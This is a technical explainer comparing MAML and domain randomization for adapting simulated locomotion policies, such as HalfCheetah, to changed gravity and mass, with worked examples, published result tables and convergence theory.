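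The term matters in the two-mass example from the previous section. A joint with relative mass m receives action a and reward −(a/m − 1)², and m is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The inner gradient is 2(m − a)/m², so a step multiplies the error m − a by 1 − 2α/m². With α = 0.1, one step removes 80% of the error when m = 0.5 (a factor of 0.2) but only 9% when m = 1.5 (a factor of 0.91).

| Training objective | Initial action | Average reward before the step | Average reward after the step |
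|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0.60 | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| First-order MAML | 0.84 | −0.32 | −0.09 |
| Full MAML | 1.20 | −0.99 | −0.06 |

Full MAML's initial torque is close to the one the heavy body needs, because one gradient step removes most of the light body's error anyway. In this example, 1 + αH is the same factor, 1 − 2α/m², so the full outer gradient reduces the weight of the light body's remaining error to a fifth. The first-order version omits this factor, so its initial torque is closer to the one the light body needs.

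Full MAML has the worst average in the table before adaptation, so a MAML policy's poor zero-shot score is not evidence that meta-training failed.

In this example, a step can also make the policy worse outside the training range. At m = 0.3 the factor is −1.22, so the step overshoots by more than the original error. Starting from 1.20, the reward falls from −9.0 to −13.4. The gradient for the light body points in the right direction, but the step size was chosen for masses of 0.5 and above and is too large here.

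### Why both loops are noisy

The example used exact gradients. In locomotion the algorithm has to estimate them, usually without being able to differentiate through the simulator. The policy chooses its actions at random from a distribution, and the policy gradient is

∇J(θ, ξ) = E[ R(τ) ∇ log π_θ(τ) ],

where τ is an episode, R(τ) its return, and log π_θ(τ) the sum of the log-probabilities of the actions taken in it. A step along this gradient makes the actions of high-return episodes more likely. The estimate averages over K episodes, and its error shrinks only with the square root of K, so halving the error of a 20-episode estimate takes 80 episodes. Finn and colleagues reduced the noise by subtracting a predicted return, which they fitted separately for each task. Even so, the *Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* considers methods of this kind poorly suited to problems that call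 for stable adaptation within very few episodes.

Sampling adds noise to the outer loop twice, first through the episodes used to adjust the weights and again through the episodes used to test them. It also introduces a bias. Because return is not a linear function of the weights, the average return after noisy inner steps differs from the return after one exact step, which is what the objective above contains. *On the Convergence Theory of Debiased Model-Agnostic Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) changes the objective to assume a noisy step, as at test time, and derives an unbiased outer gradient for it.

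The Hessian is harder to estimate than the gradient. Differentiating the policy gradient once more gives

H = E[ R(τ) ( ∇² log π_θ(τ) + ∇ log π_θ(τ) ∇ log π_θ(τ)ᵀ ) ].

The product of gradients appears because changing θ also changes how likely each episode is. Automatic differentiation of the usual training formula misses this product because it treats the episodes as fixed data. Rothfuss and colleagues found this error in the original MAML code for reinforcement learning, although the theory behind the code was sound. Because of the error, the outer updates gave the initial policy no credit for collecting episodes that led to a better inner step.

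In one experiment, an agent must find which corner of a square gives a reward, and it receives none until it is close. Meta-training with the original MAML code did not teach the agent to search usefully. With a better gradient estimator, the initial policy learned to visit all four corners. A change of mass probably requires less deliberate exploration, because it affects the body's motion at every step of an ordinary gait.

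### TRPO-MAML and ProMP

Finn and colleagues used the plain policy gradient for the inner step and TRPO (trust region policy optimization) for the outer one, a combination known as TRPO-MAML. TRPO improves the return while limiting how much each update can change the policy's action probabilities. Enforcing this limit requires second derivatives, which would become third derivatives in MAML because the adjusted weights already contain a gradient. Finn and colleagues avoided computing third derivatives by using finite differences, which estimate a derivative from values at two nearby points, with some approximation error.

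ProMP (proximal meta-policy search), by Rothfuss and colleagues, changes both the Hessian estimate and the outer update. Its Hessian estimator restores part of the missing product but omits the terms for how a change of weights alters the returns expected after each action. Those terms are particularly hard to estimate, so omitting them makes the estimate less noisy, but biased. With DiCE, an unbiased estimator, the standard deviation of the outer gradient was on average 60% higher than with ProMP's, and the policies learned more slowly.

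For the outer update, ProMP replaces TRPO with PPO's clipping rule, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion. ProMP also penalizes changes to the initial policy, since the inner episodes came from its old version. These limits let the algorithm take five outer steps from the same episodes before collecting new ones.

On six MuJoCo tasks, ProMP learned from fewer samples than TRPO-MAML and reached higher returns. Two of the tasks required Hopper and a walker to adapt to changed dynamics, so the improvement was not limited to new goals. However, the experiments compared ProMP only with other gradient-based meta-learning methods, not with domain randomization.

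### Evolution-strategies MAML

A different way to deal with the Hessian is to do without it. Song, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *ES-MAML*, treat adaptation as a black box that turns initial weights into a return. Their outer loop repeats these steps:

1. Draw n values ξᵢ, and for each one a random vector gᵢ with as many components as the policy has weights.
2. Perturb the initial weights to θ + σgᵢ, where σ sets the size of the perturbation.
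3. Adapt the perturbed policy to the dynamics ξᵢ.
4. Run the adapted policy and record its return vᵢ.
5. Update the initial weights with step size β:

θ ← θ + (β / σn) (v₁g₁ + v₂g₂ + … + vₙgₙ).

The algorithm moves the initial weights in the direction of perturbations that led to a high return after adaptation. It never differentiates the adaptation step, so it needs no second derivatives. The adaptation step similarly tries K random perturbations for one episode each, then moves the weights according to the returns.

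The randomness is in the policy's weights, so its actions can be deterministic. This could make adaptation safer for an unstable body, which a few random torques might knock over.

From five episodes of 200 actions, a policy gradient can learn from 1,000 state-action pairs, while an evolution strategy has only five returns. Song, Gao and colleagues still found their evolution-strategy version of MAML competitive when episodes were few. It was as good as or better than policy-gradient MAML at running forwards or backwards, but generally worse at matching a target speed. Some policy-gradient runs failed badly with so few episodes. The comparison used only three runs per method, and the tasks changed the goal, not the physics.

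They also built a version that estimates the Hessian (the second-derivative term) and compared it with one that omits it. On Ant, omitting it led to faster learning, which suggests that a noisy estimate of the Hessian can be worse than none. In the four-corners game, including it gave slightly better results, but both versions varied a lot between runs.

The adaptation step need not be differentiable, so a user can replace the gradient step with hill climbing, for example, which tries small random changes and keeps the best policy found so far. Unlike a gradient step, hill climbing cannot lower the estimated return, although that estimate comes from a few noisy episodes.

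### Adapting a policy or a model of the dynamics

The same two loops can train a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The inner step then reduces the network's prediction error on recent experience, and a planner uses the updated network to choose actions. GrBAL, a MAML-style method for legged robots, works this way. RL² keeps its weights fixed at test time and adapts by updating the hidden state of a recurrent network.

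A dynamics model gets much more information from each simulator step than a policy gradient does. On HalfCheetah, each action is followed by 17 observed numbers to compare with the model's predictions, and each error shows directly how the prediction was wrong. A policy gradient must be estimated from rewards, which don't directly show which of many actions helped. A model can therefore adapt from a fraction of an episode, while a policy typically needs many episodes. The model can also learn about a heavier body without any reward, although the planner still needs a reward function to compare actions.

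The *Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* lists better sample efficiency and the option of reusing old data in meta-training among the advantages of learned models. But methods that use them need more components and can end up with a lower final return. Papers may use the name MAML both for methods that adapt a dynamics model and for methods that adapt a policy, but a robot's adapting its dynamics model within a second is not evidence that a policy-gradient step would work as quickly.

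### What the 2017 locomotion experiments varied

Finn and colleagues tested MAML on a HalfCheetah and an Ant, varying the robots' goals while keeping mass, gravity and motor strength the same. In one set of tasks, the robot had to match a target speed, drawn between 0 and 2 for the cheetah and between 0 and 3 for the ant. In the other, it had to run either forwards or backwards. The policy did not observe the target speed or direction and had to adapt to it through the rewards.

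For the cheetah running forwards or backwards, the average returns were:

| Gradient steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | −51 | 293 | 313 | 316 |

The first gradient step accounts for 94% of the total gain. This is strong evidence that 20 episodes can be enough to change a gait completely if meta-training has prepared the weights for it.

MAML's reinforcement-learning experiments varied the goal, such as which way to run, so they are much weaker evidence about changed physics. The main baseline was a policy trained on all the tasks together and then fine-tuned, which resembles domain randomization applied to goals. MAML beat this baseline easily, and in some cases the baseline did worse than random initial weights. But a single policy can't do well in both directions if its input doesn't indicate which way to run. If running the wrong way loses as much reward as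 running the right way gains, the best it can do on average is stand still. One memoryless policy can walk with many different masses, so domain randomization should be a much stronger baseline when masses vary.

The signal for adaptation is also clearer when the goal changes than when the dynamics do. Suppose the reward is velocity in the required direction, and the initial policy runs forwards in one episode. That episode pushes the weights one way if the task is to run forwards and the opposite way if it is to run backwards. If the goal stays the same but the body has 20% more mass, running forwards is still right, and the gradient differs only because the body moves a little differently. That difference could easily be smaller than the noise in a gradient estimated from 20 episodes.

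MAML's definition covers changed dynamics. In the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026), tasks can likewise differ in reward, dynamics or starting states. But the 2017 experiments did not change the robots' dynamics, and they drew test goals from the same ranges as training goals, so they did not test out-of-distribution shifts.

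## Which method does better on HalfCheetah when gravity or mass leaves the training range?

Domain randomization outscored MAML in nine of the ten HalfCheetah tests that Song and colleagues published in 2020, including five of the six outside the training range. MAML won only at double gravity, and a reporting error makes that result uncertain. These tests changed the simulated physics, whereas the 2017 MAML experiments varied the robot's goal.

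### The design of the 2020 comparison

Song and colleagues ran the comparison to support their own method, PADA (policy adaptation with data aggregation). PADA learns to predict how the next state in the target environment differs from what the source policy would have produced, and picks actions that cancel the difference. Domain randomization and MAML were baselines. A fifth policy applied PADA to a policy already trained with domain randomization.

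| Policy | Training dynamics | Simulator steps in training | Steps of adaptation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source policy | normal | 2 million | none |
| Domain randomization | 70% to 130% of normal | 2 million | none |
| MAML | randomized, range not stated | 400 million | 20,000 or 80,000 |
| PADA | normal | 2 million | 80,000 |
| PADA with domain randomization | 70% to 130% of normal | 2 million | 80,000 |

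HalfCheetah acts every 0.05 seconds, so domain randomization's 2 million training steps are about 28 hours of running. MAML trained for 200 times as long, with 400 million steps, or about 231 days. It also adapted on 17 or 67 minutes of running in the target, while domain randomization received no target data. If only the amount of data mattered, MAML should have done much better than domain randomization.

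Each test changed either gravity or the body's mass to 50%, 80%, 120%, 150% or 200% of normal. The 80% and 120% tests lie inside the range used for domain randomization, and the other three lie outside it. Song and colleagues ran 100 episodes for each of five random seeds, so each score is an average over 500 episodes.

An episode ended early if the cheetah fell, but the paper does not give the height or angle that counted as a fall. This rule penalizes a fast but unstable gait more than the standard HalfCheetah does.

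### The returns

These are the mean returns, with standard deviations after the ± sign, when gravity changed:

| Policy | 50% | 80% | 120% | 150% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source policy | 1,550 ± 1,091 | 4,445 ± 638 | 4,592 ± 201 | 2,544 ± 916 | −157 ± 26 |
| Domain randomization | 2,283 ± 1,564 | 4,839 ± 1,135 | 5,236 ± 1,180 | 2,896 ± 554 | −44 ± 423 |
| MAML, 20,000 steps | 854 ± 693 | 1,811 ± 664 | 1,896 ± 651 | 1,575 ± 653 | 831 ± 718 |
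| MAML, 80,000 steps | 876 ± 712 | 1,779 ± 670 | 1,894 ± 645 | 1,569 ± 647 | 823 ± 721 |
| PADA | 2,695 ± 1,167 | 4,739 ± 279 | 4,889 ± 164 | 2,998 ± 267 | 1,531 ± 401 |
| PADA with domain randomization | 3,230 ± 1,281 | 5,037 ± 658 | 4,934 ± 720 | 3,201 ± 522 | 1,432 ± 496 |

And when mass changed:

| Policy | 50% | 80% | 120% | 150% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source policy | 921 ± 1,192 | 3,343 ± 2,317 | 4,166 ± 495 | 2,045 ± 665 | −150 ± 27 |
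| Domain randomization | 1,665 ± 1,357 | 3,823 ± 1,945 | 3,933 ± 1,791 | 2,636 ± 1,105 | 945 ± 1,134 |
| MAML, 20,000 steps | 854 ± 693 | 1,811 ± 664 | 1,896 ± 651 | 1,575 ± 653 | 831 ± 718 |
| MAML, 80,000 steps | 876 ± 712 | 1,779 ± 670 | 1,894 ± 645 | 1,569 ± 647 | 823 ± 721 |
| PADA | 3,272 ± 753 | 4,915 ± 380 | 4,585 ± 376 | 3,557 ± 183 | 1,399 ± 500 |
| PADA with domain randomization | 2,674 ± 1,010 | 5,349 ± 556 | 4,854 ± 592 | 3,277 ± 875 | 1,617 ± 491 |

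At 120% gravity, domain randomization scored 2.8 times as high as MAML. If the episodes ran for the full 1,000 steps, the cheetah trained with domain randomization averaged 5.2 to 5.8 metres per second and the one trained with MAML averaged 1.9 to 2.5. Domain randomization also kept a clear lead at 50% and 150% gravity, so leaving the training range did not by itself give MAML the advantage.

At double gravity the order reversed, with domain randomization scoring −44 and MAML about 825. MAML's score is still low, equivalent to roughly 1 metre per second over a full episode. At double mass, domain randomization scored 945, slightly above MAML, but its standard deviation of 1,134 is larger than its mean, so some episodes must have gone well and others very badly.

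The source policy's scores of about −150 at 200% are odd if the cheetah just falls over. HalfCheetah has no penalty for falling, and the penalty for large actions is at most 0.6 per step, so a cheetah that stayed in place would need at least 261 steps to lose 157 points. Either it struggled for a long time without falling or it moved backwards. The small standard deviation suggests it behaved similarly in every episode.

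### How certain are the differences?

The standard deviations combine variation between episodes of the same policy with variation between seeds, and Song and colleagues do not report the two separately. If the seeds are five separately trained policies and most of the variation is between them, the standard error of each mean could be about half its standard deviation. If the 500 episodes are effectively independent, the standard error is about 1/22 of the standard deviation.

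Domain randomization leads MAML by more than four standard errors at 80% and 120% gravity, even on the pessimistic assumption. MAML leads by about two standard errors at 200% gravity. The gap at 200% mass is only 0.2 standard errors on the pessimistic assumption and 2 on the optimistic one, so it is best treated as a tie.

The evidence is weaker for the paper's claim that domain randomization "significantly" outperformed the source policy inside the training range. Under the pessimistic assumption, none of the four in-range differences is much larger than one standard error, and in one the source policy did better.

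### The identical MAML rows

The MAML scores in the two tables match to two decimal places in all five means and all five standard deviations, for both amounts of adaptation data. Doubling gravity and doubling mass are different tests, and even two runs of the same test with different random seeds would hardly ever agree this closely, so at least one table almost certainly has the wrong MAML scores. The paper gives no way to tell which, and the project page of Song and colleagues has no correction.

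If the MAML scores belong to gravity, MAML beat domain randomization at double gravity, and its performance under changed mass is unknown. If they belong to mass, domain randomization matched MAML at double mass and beat it at every other mass tested, and there are no valid MAML scores for gravity.

In both cases, domain randomization did better than MAML from 50% to 150% of whichever parameter the scores describe. The only evidence that MAML copes better with very large shifts is one column that may not be about gravity. Both sets of scores could also be wrong, in which case the study has no usable evidence about MAML.

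### Did MAML adapt?

Using 80,000 steps of adaptation data instead of 20,000 changed MAML's mean return by between −32 and +22, lowering it slightly in four of the five columns. Song and colleagues added the 20,000-step test because 80,000 steps seemed inconsistent with MAML's purpose of learning from a few examples. They reasonably concluded that the amount of adaptation data did not explain why MAML trailed PADA.

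The result does not establish that MAML had adapted. MAML may have gained all it could from the first 20,000 steps, much as the cheetah of Finn and colleagues gained most from its first gradient step. Or the gradient steps may have barely changed the return, in which case both rows show roughly the initial policy's return. A score from before adaptation would distinguish these cases. Finn and colleagues reported one, but Song and colleagues did not.

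The number of gradient steps is also ambiguous. According to the paper, MAML adapted "10 times with 80k samples". If this means ten gradient steps sharing the data, each step used 8,000 simulator steps, or eight full-length episodes. In the smaller test, each would have used only two episodes. Cutting the data to a quarter doubles the error of a gradient estimate, but the means and standard deviations didn't change much. Updates too small to affect the gait would explain this, but a policy that had already stopped improving could produce the same pattern.

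### MAML's training range and tuning

Song and colleagues give the 70% to 130% range only for domain randomization. For MAML, they mention only "a distribution of source environments". They describe both methods as using randomized source dynamics, so the same range is a reasonable guess for MAML. But if MAML trained on 50% to 200%, none of its tests went outside its training range, and its poor scores would be even harder to explain. They also don't say whether one MAML policy handled both gravity and mass or a separate policy was trained for each.

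The paper also doesn't give the hyperparameters, the numerical settings chosen before training, for MAML. Its hyperparameter table covers the source policy, PADA, PPO and two other adaptation methods, but not MAML. For PADA, the table also lists alternatives that Song and colleagues tried, including four amounts of adaptation data and two rates of random exploration.

MAML has several settings that could greatly affect its results. The *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML)* documentation page for garage, a reinforcement-learning library, lists defaults of 40 tasks per batch, one inner gradient update, an inner step size of 0.1 and an outer step size of 0.001. *Fast and Robust*, a 2025 paper on choosing training tasks, used 0.1 for both step sizes. Its outer step size is 100 times garage's default, so a reader cannot assume a standard value when none is reported.

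The paper gives only the totals for meta-training, which are 500 batches and 400 million steps, or 800,000 steps per batch. Each batch could have been 40 tasks with 20 full-length episodes each, but many other combinations give the same number. The paper also doesn't specify which implementation it used. If it used the original code of Finn and colleagues, the error that Rothfuss and colleagues found in the outer gradient would have affected the results.

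MAML's scores suggest that something went wrong. The source policy, which used neither randomization nor adaptation, scored about 2.5 times as much as MAML at 80% gravity and 2.4 times as much at 120%. MAML's objective does not require such low scores. An exact and sufficiently small gradient step from a good domain-randomization policy cannot reduce its return in the target environment. The best MAML solution should therefore be at least about as good after adaptation as the best domain-randomization solution, provided the step size can be small enough and both use the same network and training range. MAML's deficit must come from noise, a poor step size, incomplete training or some other practical problem. Its noisy double loop could plausibly make it trail even inside the training range.

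The experiment is therefore good evidence that a MAML run can do much worse than domain randomization even with far more data, but only weak evidence about how well a carefully tuned MAML policy would do. A replication would need to report MAML's training range, its step sizes and its return before adaptation.

### Domain randomization outside its range

In Song and colleagues' experiments, domain randomization beat the source policy in all six tests outside the training range, by an average of about 600 points. Inside the range, its average advantage was about 320 points, and at 120% mass it scored 233 points less than the source policy. These scores only partly support their conclusion that domain randomization helps inside its training range but not far outside it.

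Crossing the edge of the training range at 130% did not cause an obvious collapse either. Between 120% and 150% gravity, domain randomization's return fell by 45%. The source policy's return also fell by 45%, although it trained only at normal gravity and 130% was not a boundary for it. Between 120% and 150% mass, domain randomization lost 33% of its return and the source policy lost 51%. Much of the decline may therefore come from the heavier load on the motors rather than from leaving the range. There are no tests between 120% and 150%, so the results would not show a small drop near 130%.

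A raw return cannot separate these causes, and the tables have no policy trained directly in each target. The best score that any of the listed policies reached still gives a minimum for what was possible. Dividing domain randomization's gain over the source policy by the largest gain in the same column gives a rough version of the recovered share from the first section:

| Target | Gain from domain randomization | Largest gain by any policy | Share recovered |
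|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity 50% | 733 | 1,681 | 44% |
| Gravity 150% | 352 | 657 | 54% |
| Gravity 200% | 113 | 1,688 | 7% |
| Mass 50% | 744 | 2,350 | 32% |
| Mass 150% | 590 | 1,512 | 39% |
| Mass 200% | 1,094 | 1,767 | 62% |

The true shares of the loss recovered could be lower, because a policy trained in the target might do better than any policy in the tables. Even so, domain randomization failed almost completely only at double gravity. At double mass it recovered up to 62% of the known loss on average, though results varied widely between episodes. The paper's statement that domain randomization "fails to adapt completely" at 200% fits the gravity result much better than the mass result.

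The paper does not specify whether mass and gravity varied separately or together during training. If they varied together, some episodes had both close to 130%, and the same strides would need up to 1.69 times the normal torque by the scaling argument. A body at 150% mass and normal gravity would then be outside the training range for mass but within the range of torques the policy had practised. This could explain part of the gain at 150%, but not the gain at 50%, where the load is much lighter.

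### The dip at 120% mass

Domain randomization averaged 3,933 at 120% mass, which is inside its training range, lower than the source policy's 4,166. The most likely explanation is a minority of very bad episodes. Domain randomization's reported mean and standard deviation would match a case where 17% of episodes earned nothing and the rest earned 4,750, or one where four seeds always scored about 4,830 and a fifth always scored about 350. In both cases, a typical episode would score higher than the source policy's average.

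When PADA adapted the randomized policy to 120% mass, the average rose to 4,854 and the standard deviation fell to 592. PADA is designed to reproduce the motion that the original policy produces under normal physics, so it needs a good gait to copy. If it started from the same five networks, the bad episodes probably came from a policy that had learned to run but sometimes lost control of the heavier body, rather than from a network that could not run at all.

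Another study also found a dip inside the training range. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compared policies trained without domain randomization and with four increasingly wide ranges. Covering the test dynamics did not always improve transfer, and wider ranges lowered performance for several combinations of algorithm and task. In the 2020 comparison, the domain randomization policy had to learn a range of bodies in the same 2 million steps that the source policy used for one, so longer training might have removed some of its bad episodes.

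PADA alone did better than MAML in all ten tests and better than domain randomization in eight. Song and colleagues describe it as the most stable method because it had the smallest variance, but its standard deviation was the smallest in only six tests. At 200%, the source policy had the smallest standard deviation, but it failed consistently. Combining PADA with domain randomization gave the highest mean in six tests, so the two methods are better seen as complementary.

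### Tests from 2025 and 2026

A search found no paper from 2025 or 2026 that directly compares domain randomization and MAML on HalfCheetah with gravity or mass outside the training range. Several recent papers include parts of that comparison.

*Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) uses both methods but applies them to separate problems. It trains zero-shot policies with domain randomization and TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and uses MAML for few-shot adaptation, so its scores cannot be used to rank the two methods.

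*Fast and Robust* also tests the two methods on different tasks. Its meta-learning tasks include HalfCheetah and Walker2d with different masses and target speeds, while its domain-randomization tasks use a landing game and two robot arms. It tests the meta-learned policies on 100 tasks drawn uniformly from the task space, so those tests do not measure extrapolation.

*Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) has the closest recent physics set-up. It varies body mass, joint damping, friction and motor strength on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. Each change multiplies a property across the relevant body parts, so a mass factor of 0.5 halves the mass of every link. The space of dynamics has 8 to 36 dimensions, depending on the body. The baselines include rapid motor adaptation, which estimates the dynamics from recent movement, and SAC with domain randomization, but not MAML.

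*MAVEN* (2026) compares a meta-learned policy with domain randomization under changed mass, but on quadrotors (four-rotor drones) rather than HalfCheetah. The domain-randomization policy was trained on masses from 250 to 500 grams, and the tests used 260, 330, 440 and 550 grams. MAVEN's policy came close to policies trained for each specific mass. The domain-randomization policy flew more cautiously, especially on the lighter quadrotors, where it used high throttle less often because it also had to keep heavy ones stable.

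This ranking is the opposite of the one on HalfCheetah, but MAVEN's policy infers the mass as it flies, so its success does not show that MAML's gradient steps would work. The quadrotor's mass shift is also much smaller. The heaviest quadrotor was 10% above the upper edge of the training range, whereas a HalfCheetah at double mass is 54% above an upper edge of 130% of normal mass.

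## When is it worth training for adaptation instead of average performance?

MAML did much worse than domain randomization on HalfCheetah, although in principle it should do at least as well after adaptation. Gao and Sener (2020), in *Modeling and Optimization Trade-off in Meta-learning*, treat such results as a trade-off in which MAML has the better objective for a policy that will adapt, but that objective is harder to optimize. Which effect is larger depends on the training budget and on how the tasks differ.

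Domain randomization is usually a zero-shot method, but Gao and Sener use it to find starting weights. They train the policy for average return, then update it with gradient steps in the target environment, as one would a MAML policy. They call this "domain randomized search".

### Modeling error and optimization error

Gao and Sener work with a loss, which in reinforcement learning is the negative of the return. Domain randomization minimizes the average loss before adaptation, and MAML minimizes the average loss after one gradient step.

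A method's modeling error is the value of its objective at the best possible weights, which would take unlimited data and a perfect optimizer to find. Its optimization error is the gap between those weights and the ones a real training run reaches. This gap includes the effects of sampling too few tasks or episodes and of stopping too early.

By these definitions, domain randomization's modeling error is a loss before adaptation, while MAML's is a loss after adaptation. A user choosing between them for a policy that will adapt should compare their losses after adaptation.

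### A worked example with two tasks

Suppose a policy has a single weight x and faces two equally likely tasks. Each task's loss is Q(x − x*)²/2, where x* is the best weight for the task and the curvature Q sets how steeply the loss rises away from x*. Task A has Q = 1 and x* = 0, and task B has Q = 4 and x* = 1. The adaptation step has size 0.2.

One gradient step subtracts 0.2Q(x − x*) from x, which multiplies the error x − x* by 1 − 0.2Q. This factor is 0.8 for task A and 0.2 for task B, so one step removes 20% of the error on A and 80% on B.

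| Training objective | Starting x | Loss before the step (A, B) | Average before | Loss after the step (A, B) | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0.8 | 0.32, 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.205, 0.003 | 0.104 |
| First-order MAML | 0.5 | 0.125, 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.080, 0.020 | 0.050 |
| Full MAML | 0.2 | 0.02, 1.28 | 0.65 | 0.013, 0.051 | 0.032 |

Each starting point is a weighted average of the two tasks' best weights, 0 and 1. Domain randomization weights each task by Q, which gives (1 × 0 + 4 × 1)/5 = 0.8. This starting point is close to the best weight for B because errors on B count four times as much.

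MAML minimizes the loss after the step, which is Q(1 − 0.2Q)²(x − x*)²/2. It therefore weights each task by Q(1 − 0.2Q)², which is 0.64 for A and 0.16 for B, and starts at 0.16/0.80 = 0.2. Task A now counts four times as much as B because the step removes most of the error on B. Gao and Sener derive the same weights for linear regression with many variables, where Q becomes a matrix.

Changes in mass can produce this pattern. In the earlier single-joint example, the light body has the higher curvature, like task B, because a small change in torque alters its acceleration more.

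If the policy never takes the adaptation step, MAML's loss is more than three times that of domain randomization. With one adaptation step, it is less than a third. In this example, domain randomization needs four adaptation steps to get below the loss MAML reaches in one. At the 4,000 simulator steps per update that Finn and colleagues used, the three extra updates would take 12,000 simulator steps. That is very little in a simulator, but a real robot that acts every 0.05 seconds would need ten minutes to run that many steps.

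Optimization error also affects MAML more in this example. Domain randomization's objective has an average curvature of 2.5, while MAML's has only 0.4 because the adaptation step flattens both losses. The same error in the estimated gradient therefore moves MAML's solution 6.25 times as far. A persistent gradient error of 0.24 would shift domain randomization's starting point by about 0.1 and MAML's by 0.6. The 0.6 shift would raise MAML's loss after adaptation to 0.104, the same as that of perfectly trained domain randomization.

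This effect appears in Gao and Sener's bounds for linear regression, which limit how far a solution computed from finite data can be from the ideal one. Both bounds grow as the smallest curvature of the average objective shrinks. In simulations with one variable, MAML almost always had lower loss after adaptation when there were many tasks and many data points per task. With few of both, domain randomization was often better even after adaptation.

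### How many samples each method needs

For neural networks, the usual theoretical target is an ε-stationary point, where the expected size of the objective's gradient is at most ε. Training has nearly levelled off there, but the policy may still be poor. Gao and Sener cite O(1/ε⁴) samples for domain randomization and O(1/ε⁶) for MAML. At these rates, halving ε multiplies the required samples by 16 for domain randomization and 64 for MAML.

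In *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms*, Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2019) proved that MAML needs at most O(1/ε²) outer updates, with O(1/ε⁴) samples for each. The samples per update are the number of tasks multiplied by the amount of data from each task, both of which grow as 1/ε².

MAML needs more data from each task because noise in the inner step biases the outer gradient, and this bias does not cancel over many updates as ordinary gradient noise does. Fallah and colleagues bound it by

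αLσ/√D,

where α is the inner step size, L limits how quickly each task's gradient can change, σ is the noise in a single sample's gradient, and D is the number of samples in the inner step. Adding more tasks does not reduce this bias. To bring it down to ε, D has to grow as 1/ε².

For both methods, the proofs assume that the loss is bounded below, that its gradient changes at a limited rate, and that the gradients have limited variance between tasks and between samples. For MAML, they also assume that the second derivatives change at a limited rate, that estimates of these derivatives have limited variance, and that α is at most 1/(6L).

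Walking robots may not satisfy these conditions well. A tiny change in the policy's weights can determine whether a foot catches the ground, so the return can change abruptly, although random actions smooth out the average. Fallah and colleagues also assume that each task's data come from a fixed distribution, but in reinforcement learning the data distribution changes with the policy's weights. The same group later extended the analysis to reinforcement learning.

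In the two-task example L is 4, so the proof covers only step sizes α of at most 1/24, where MAML gains almost nothing over domain randomization. At α = 1/24, MAML would start at 0.75 instead of 0.2, and its loss after one step would be only about 1% lower.

Gao and Sener extend the analysis to the adaptation phase and show that training with either domain randomization or MAML reduces the number of gradient steps needed on a new task. If both methods have the same modeling error, domain randomization has a lower upper bound on error at every positive step size. If MAML's modeling error is much lower, its bound can be lower. Comparing upper bounds gives some indication of which method will do better, but doesn't prove it.

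First-order MAML omits second derivatives, which causes an error that more data cannot remove. Fallah and colleagues proved that it cannot in general reduce the gradient of MAML's objective below a level proportional to the inner step size and to how much the tasks' gradients differ. In the two-task example, it settles at 0.5 however long it trains, which is not the optimum of MAML's objective. Its loss after adaptation is still less than half that of domain randomization, so it can be useful, and it needs less computation than full MAML.

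### Better algorithms for the same objective

The O(1/ε⁶) rate belongs to the standard MAML algorithm, and other algorithms can optimize the same objective with fewer samples. Chen, Sun and Yin (2020), in *Solving Stochastic Compositional Optimization is Nearly as Easy as Solving Stochastic Optimization*, reached the O(1/ε⁴) rate of ordinary gradient descent for MAML on a finite set of tasks. (Their paper writes it as ε⁻² because their ε limits the squared gradient.)

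Chen and colleagues' algorithm keeps a running estimate of the adjusted weights for each task instead of estimating them from scratch at every update. When the initial weights change, it shifts the old estimate by the approximate change in the adjusted weights, then mixes in a new sample. Old data therefore remain useful, and the inner step no longer needs a large batch. They tested the algorithm on fitting sine waves, with 100 training tasks. Domain randomization over a continuous range almost never produces the same physics twice, so a user would first have to choose a fixed set of simulators.

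A second approach uses large inner batches only rarely. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *Biased Stochastic Gradient Descent for Conditional Stochastic Optimization* that MAML belongs to a wider class of problems in which one average is nested inside another. In *On the Bias-Variance-Cost Tradeoff of Stochastic Optimization*, Hu, Chen and He (2021) reduced the computation needed for this class to O(1/ε⁴), ignoring logarithmic factors.

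The method draws the inner batch size at random from 1, 2, 4 and so on, with each size half as likely as the one before. It computes how much the gradient changes from using half the batch to using all of it, then divides that change by the probability of drawing that size. If the largest batch has 1,024 samples, the average batch has only about 5.5. The estimate has no more bias than if every batch had 1,024 samples, but each estimate is noisier.

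Both results assume that the weights do not affect which samples the algorithm receives, so they do not directly cover policies that collect their own episodes. They show, however, that MAML's nested optimization need not make it slower than domain randomization. The locomotion experiments that compare the two methods used the older algorithms.

### The 2020 tests

Gao and Sener compared the methods on eight sets of simulated tasks. Four used Hopper, Walker2d or HalfCheetah, and four came from Meta-World, a collection of tasks for a simulated robot arm. They tested domain randomization with PPO against ProMP, and domain randomization with TRPO against TRPO-MAML.

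| Task set | What varied | Test tasks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random physics | mass, inertia, damping, friction | same distribution as training | domain randomization better |
| Walker2d, random physics | mass, inertia, damping, friction | same distribution as training | domain randomization better |
| HalfCheetah, target speed | required speed | same distribution as training | MAML better with larger budgets |
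| Walker2d, target speed | required speed | same distribution as training | domain randomization better or comparable |
| ML1-Push | puck and goal positions | different positions | domain randomization better or comparable |
| ML1-Reach | goal position | different positions | domain randomization better or comparable |
| ML10 | manipulation task and positions | tasks absent from training | MAML better with larger budgets |
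| ML45 | manipulation task and positions | tasks absent from training | lead alternated |

Both methods received the same number of simulator steps. MAML collects episodes before and after its inner update, so each of its iterations uses twice as many steps. In the locomotion tests, it ran for 1,000 iterations and domain randomization ran for 2,000. With 40 tasks per iteration, 20 episodes per batch and 200 actions per episode, each method used up to 320 million steps. In the HalfCheetah comparison by Song and colleagues, domain randomization had trained for only 2 million steps.

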